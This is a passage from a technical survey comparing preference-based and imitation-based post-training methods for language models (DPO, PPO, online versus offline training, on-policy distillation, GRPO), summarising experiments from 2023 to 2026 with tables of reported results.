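Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that DPO's good results came partly from comparisons with badly tuned PPO. They also gave an example of how the DPO loss can fail. In it, the starting model writes each of two outputs half the time and never writes a third, and the only comparison favours the first output over the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second output has zero probability, so a policy that writes the first output 10 per cent of the time and the third 90 per cent minimises it. PPO's optimal policy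 always writes the first, because the KL penalty rules out anything the starting model never writes.

The example depends on the starting model giving the third output zero probability. If that probability were even slightly above zero, a reward model could wrongly give the output a very high score, and PPO could learn to produce it too. Xu and colleagues accept that reward models make such mistakes. Their more practical point is that PPO generates outputs during training and applies the KL penalty to them, so it can detect when the policy moves towards strange outputs. DPO trains only on the outputs in its dataset. In a small artificial test, the probability of an output that appeared in no comparison rose from 0.11 to 0.23 under DPO.

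Xu and colleagues found the same weakness on a dataset of safety comparisons, using separate models to judge the results. A 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 99.5 per cent of the time after PPO but only 55.4 per cent after DPO. Cloning safe answers from the same dataset before DPO raised the DPO figure to 71.8 per cent. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own new answers, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9 per cent, although the answers were less helpful than PPO's. This version needs a separate reward model and newly generated outputs, both of which DPO was meant to remove.

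On Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better 42 per cent of the time and DPO's better 30 per cent, with ties in the rest. The table shows how much PPO's results depended on its settings. The dialogue figures are scores from a separate reward model, and the programming figures are the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts.

| Training | Dialogue | Programming |
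|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| PPO with small batches | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| Adding normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| Adding large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| Adding a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

An advantage is PPO's estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected, and normalising puts these estimates on a common scale. Larger batches average each update over more outputs. The last change slowly updates the reference model in the KL penalty towards the policy, so the policy can move further from the supervised model.

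With poor settings, PPO made the programming model much worse than the supervised one. Changing the same settings hardly affected the dialogue results, where the reward came from human preferences. Poor tuning is therefore a better explanation for PPO's failures on code than for its weaker results on dialogue or summaries.

PPO's largest advantage was on difficult programming contest problems, of which it solved 22.4 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for the supervised model. DPO solved none and often wrote meaningless code. The reward was whether a program passed its tests, so these results compare the algorithms but provide little evidence about learning from people. Xu and colleagues did not test Reddit summaries, and they used GPT-4 or other models to judge conversation. Their results therefore do not contradict the finding that people preferred DPO's summaries, although that finding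 comes from one modest test against a PPO model that may have been poorly tuned.

### DPO and PPO in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite different sides of this dispute. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) cites the 2023 DPO results as evidence that PPO does worse, more than a year after Xu and colleagues found the opposite. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted method for training on preferences and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency. Many public datasets also consist of ready-made pairs, which suit DPO. These are good reasons to use DPO, but its popularity does not show that it produces better models.

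In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still treat a reward model followed by reinforcement learning as the standard form of RLHF, with DPO as the most notable alternative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends DPO for feedback that a developer has already collected, and PPO when the model needs to try new outputs during training. Developers can also use DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence, as Olmo 3's developers did.

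## Whether the gain comes from the reward or from the model's own outputs, 2023 to 2026

RLHF differs from behavioural cloning in two ways. It learns a reward from comparisons, and it trains the policy on outputs the policy has just generated (on-policy data). When PPO beats SFT, either difference could be responsible. Some other methods change only one of them.

| What people supply | Training on fixed text | Training on the policy's own outputs |
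|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | SFT | DAgger |
| Comparisons | DPO | PPO with a reward model |

Across each row, the source of the training text changes, but what people supply stays the same. Researchers call training on fixed text "offline" and training on the policy's own outputs "online".

### The same comparisons, online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested the second row at Google DeepMind. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model's judgements as the truth. They trained this 11-billion-parameter "golden" model on human comparisons, then had it relabel four datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpful and harmless replies, and conversations from Chatbot Arena. They used the new labels to train 770-million-parameter policies in two ways:

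- **Offline:** the policy trained directly on the labelled pairs.
- **Online:** a separate preference model trained on the labelled pairs. The policy then wrote new pairs throughout its training, and the preference model picked the better output in each.

Both versions used the same loss, a variant of DPO called IPO, which pushes the gap between the two outputs towards a fixed size instead of widening it indefinitely.

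As the online and offline policies moved away from the SFT model, their quality rose and then fell. But at a given KL divergence the online policies were generally better, and their peak quality was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpful replies. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so poor offline tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

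To test whether more varied training text explained the online policies' advantage, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000, and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly. In random order, they worked little better than the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena. Slight shuffling did no harm. The pairs therefore seem to help most when they come from roughly the current version of the policy.

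Better writing in the dataset did not help either. Offline training on pairs of outputs from the finished online policy produced a poor policy, even though those outputs were much better written than the SFT model's. Pairs that included at least one output from the SFT model worked better. This is probably because the starting model would almost never write the better outputs, so learning which of two is preferred hardly changes what it does write. Developers who buy comparisons therefore have a reason to have people judge the current model's outputs, even when better ones are available.

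The offline policies were trained to give the preferred output the higher implied reward, and they did so in 60 to 70 per cent of the original pairs. The online policies did no better than chance on this measure but still wrote better outputs. Training had made the preferred outputs less probable under the offline policies and the rejected outputs even less probable, which can also reduce the DPO loss.

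The order of the training data mattered much less when Tang and colleagues cloned only the better output of each pair. Online training still beat offline training on two of the three datasets they tested this way, but training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run.

The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly but persisted in policies of up to 11 billion parameters. Since a model made all the final judgements, the experiment does not show how much people would notice the difference. It also does not fully isolate the effect of on-policy data, because only the online version had a separate preference model, which picked the better output more accurately than the offline policies did.

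### Why a reward model helps if it adds no information

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling more outputs from the policy adds none. This follows from the data processing inequality, the result that processing data can lose information but cannot create it. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why training a reward model first still helps.

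Under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO provably produce the same policy from the same comparisons, however many there are and whatever outputs they cover. The proof assumes that reward models can represent exactly the same scores as policies can through their log-probabilities, and that training always finds the best solution.

Swamy and colleagues' experiments on the TL;DR task did not match this result. They trained Pythia models on OpenAI's human comparisons, using DPO throughout. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, was trained on the same comparisons and had one extra layer.

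With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether it used all the comparisons or only a fraction. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human data.

Swamy and colleagues found evidence against several explanations for the advantage of online training, though they could not rule them out completely. The online and offline versions took the same number of updates and had the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly tripling the generated data hardly changed the results, which suggests that the advantage didn't come from extra generated text making training easier. The advantage also remained when the SFT model had written every summary in the comparisons, so it didn't depend on a wide variety of comparisons.

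However, the reward models predicted the choices in held-out comparisons better than the policies' own log-probabilities did, even though the reward models and policies had the same size and training data. The reward models were also better at picking the best of N summaries.

The proposed explanation is that checking an output is often simpler than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy that finds a route needs the right direction at every junction. A reward model can learn to check whether a finished summary of the flatmate post mentions money. DPO has to express the same preference as a probability for every token, including "Flatmate's", which comes before any mention of money. It must therefore learn, in effect, how good the finished summary could still be from each unfinished one.

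If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler rules, the available comparisons may be enough to learn how to judge summaries but not enough to learn directly how to write them. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write summaries that the learned rule rates highly. This adds no information, but it narrows the search to policies that are best under some simple reward.

In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as reward models of equal size. The explanation also predicts that online training should stop helping when checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

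- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. Online training then raised the win rate by about 1 point at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which compares a summary with a human reference. Checking then requires the reference text, and a policy that had the reference could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline training helped slightly, so the scores had not reached their limit.

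These results are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it. A policy has almost no chance to drift into unfamiliar text in a two-word summary, so we would also expect a small gain if the benefit came from on-policy data. In the ROUGE test, the reward model scored summaries without seeing the reference, so it may have been inaccurate.

Tang and colleagues' shuffled data also suggest that accurate preference judgements are not enough. The data included the preference model's judgement on every pair, but offline training could not use those judgements well. The two studies are compatible if the reward model provides better judgements and on-policy data lets the policy learn from them.

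### Demonstrations as a reward

Using demonstrations to score the policy's own outputs can also test the first row of the table. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) had a model write eight answers to each prompt. A separate network converted each answer, and the demonstrated answer, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Each answer's reward was the similarity between its list and the demonstrated answer's list, so no person had to compare outputs.

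A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way won 26.3 per cent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction-following. The model won 21.0 per cent after SFT on the same 100,000 demonstrations, and 30.7 per cent after SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Results on other tests were mixed. With another set of demonstrations, the same model solved 65.2 per cent of the programming problems in one test after SFT, but 56.7 or 62.8 per cent after reinforcement learning, depending on which network measured similarity.

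On-policy data can therefore help without any comparisons. But the reward changed as well as the source of the text. The cloning loss penalises "partner" if the demonstrator wrote "girlfriend", whereas a measure of meaning scores the two words almost the same.

### Generalisation to changed rules

In most recent work comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a program that checks answers, with no human preferences involved. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used two such tasks. In a card game, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model had to combine the numbers on four cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through city streets. After some initial SFT, they trained the model further with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of compute for each.

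They then changed the rules. Jacks, queens and kings had all counted as 10 during training but now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In navigation, the model had to answer "left" or "right" instead of giving compass directions. The prompt stated the new rule each time. Other tests changed only the images.

| Change after training | Starting model | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
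| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent probably means that the model kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. PPO also helped more when the model had more chances to correct itself. In the text version of the card game, where a checking program responded to each attempt, PPO improved performance under the new rule by 6.0 points when the model was allowed ten attempts, but by only 0.5 points when it was allowed one.

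Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, tracked performance on the card game throughout training and found that SFT helps with the changed rule at first. A Llama model's success rate under the new rule peaked at 17.5 per cent early in SFT and fell to 9.0 per cent by the end. PPO then raised it to 15.4 per cent, still below the early peak. A Qwen model peaked at 19.7 per cent, fell to 17.1 per cent by the end of SFT and returned to 19.7 per cent after PPO. In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly restored performance lost during SFT, and it could not do so once SFT had gone on for too long.

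Stopping SFT early may be less useful in practice than this result suggests, because Jin and colleagues found the best stopping point by testing on the changed rule. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask cannot do that. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, instead proposes filtering the demonstrations to narrow the gap with RL.

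There is less evidence from human preferences. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, PPO trained on preferences did better than SFT on instructions with several connected steps, but the two lost similar amounts of quality on news summaries.

### What training makes a model forget

Training on a new task can also damage old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, again with checkable answers. They ran dozens of versions of SFT and reinforcement learning and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most steeply after training on maths.

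The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, regardless of training method, and 71 per cent for the language models.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small, even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, it ends at the fully correct policy closest to the original model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives one a probability of 0.5, the other 0.1 and wrong answers 0.4. A reward for correctness is the same for both correct answers, so reinforcement learning would give them probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17, at a divergence of 0.51. If every demonstration uses the rarer answer, a perfect clone will always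 give that one. It is also fully correct, but its divergence is 2.30.

The reduction in forgetting came from training on the model's own outputs (on-policy data), not from penalising wrong answers. On the chemistry task, a model trained by cloning only the correct answers among its own attempts forgot roughly as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A model trained with a method similar to DPO, on correct and incorrect answers written by other models, forgot roughly as much as one trained with SFT.

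Cloning well-chosen demonstrations can also limit forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues cloned the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning, the copy forgot no more than that model had. In the digit experiment, they could calculate the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and cloning those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

RLHF does not automatically share this advantage. Before OpenAI added pretraining text to the training, PPO on human preferences lowered GPT-3's score on SQuADv2 much more than SFT did. The comparison is loose because the models were not equally good at the new task. But a learned reward also scores some correct answers above others, such as longer ones, and can move the policy much further from its starting point than a reward for correctness alone.

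### Making cloning gentler

Changing the cloning loss can achieve some of the same improvement without on-policy data. Jiang and colleagues show that cloning has the same update rule as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π for the demonstrated output and zero for everything else, where π is the probability the model gives that output. The demonstrated tokens the model was least likely to write therefore influence the update most. For a single token, a probability of 0.01 implies a reward of 100, while a probability of 0.5 implies a reward of 2.

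Dynamic fine-tuning, a 2025 method, cancels this effect by multiplying each token's loss by its probability. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that the method could make models drift, and added a KL penalty. The table gives average test scores after training on 100,000 maths examples or 10,000 medical ones.

| Training | Maths | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 31.4 |
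| SFT | 19.2 | 33.4 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 19.2 | 31.0 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 26.0 | 29.2 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 30.5 | 42.0 |

The KL penalty did not help ordinary SFT, but the combination worked well in both subjects. Some of cloning's reputation for poor generalisation therefore comes from the standard loss rather than from learning from fixed demonstrations.

### Small datasets and stronger teachers

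Behavioural cloning has also regained popularity, partly because the demonstrations have improved. The best-known early example is LIMA (2023), the model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Chu and colleagues describe SFT in that work as a "format teacher", meaning that the model already has the abilities from pretraining and learns from the demonstrations what form an answer should take. That would explain why so few demonstrations are enough. Their own results are consistent with this. When they skipped SFT, reinforcement learning failed completely because the base model's replies were so long and rambling that the program could not find an answer to reward.

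Learning a format differs from learning a new ability. For difficult reasoning, developers often have a larger model write the demonstrations, which is called distillation. According to *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, relatively small models can reason better after copying a stronger model than after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues found much the same with their bug-fixing agent.

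Copying a stronger model has the same weaknesses as copying people. The student model's mistakes can compound, its outputs can become less varied, and training on answers that depend on facts it never learned can teach it to guess.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation reduces compounding mistakes by having the teacher score the student's own outputs, as in DAgger:

1. The student writes an answer.
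2. The teacher processes that answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those points.

If the student begins a summary of the flatmate post with "My landlord", the teacher's probabilities will favour words that can still make the sentence accurate. Unlike a human expert, a teacher model can compute these probabilities for the whole summary in a single pass.

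One common version gives each token a reward equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.8, the reward is 0.47. If the teacher gave it only 0.05, the reward is −2.30. The total reward, averaged over the student's outputs, is minus the reverse KL divergence from the teacher.

This objective is very close to RLHF's, which minimises the reverse KL divergence from the optimal policy. If the teacher were that policy, the two methods would have the same solution. But in RLHF the policy has to find the solution from one score per output, while a teacher supplies a target for every token.

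Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, cites a report from Qwen's developers that on-policy distillation reached a leading maths score with roughly a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning needed. That figure presumably excludes the computing used to train the teacher. The benefit over behavioural cloning can also be modest. In Li and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, cloning achieved most of the improvement that DAgger did.

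When the teacher is a model, a clone is limited by that model's ability instead of a human writer's. If reinforcement learning has made the teacher better than people at some task, the clone can acquire much of that improvement by imitation, without a reward model or any new human judgements. The clone will rarely surpass its teacher, though, so developers can't improve the best available model by imitation alone and need another source of improvement, such as a reward.

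### Training pipelines in 2026

Developers now mostly combine these methods. Verma describes three kinds of training after pretraining: SFT teaches form, preference training uses a learned judge to teach taste, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses a program, such as a test of whether code runs correctly, to teach judgement. The open model Olmo 3 was trained with all three in that order. In their survey of work from 2023 to 2025, Jiang and colleagues also found a shift towards combining SFT with reinforcement learning, and towards data generated by open models.

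Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has replaced PPO in much of this work. It needs no value network. The policy generates several answers to the same question, and GRPO subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight are wrong, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

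This is one reason SFT usually comes first. DeepSeek's work on its R1 model suggested that a capable enough base model can skip SFT, but Chu and colleagues' Llama model could not. Verma had a similar problem with a 14-billion-parameter model meant to fix bugs in large programs. Reinforcement learning was stable, but the model learned little from it, and Verma turned to on-policy distillation.

Other developers mix the stages instead of running them in sequence. Jiang and colleagues describe one method that switches from reinforcement learning to SFT whenever the model does badly, and another that gives the model the beginning of an expert's answer and rewards it for finishing the answer well.

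Human comparisons now have a narrower role than they had in InstructGPT, because a program can judge mathematics and much of programming more reliably than a contractor can. A program can also check that a summary stays within 48 tokens, but it can less easily check whether the summary includes what matters to the reader. Developers still make that kind of judgement using human preferences or models trained to predict them.
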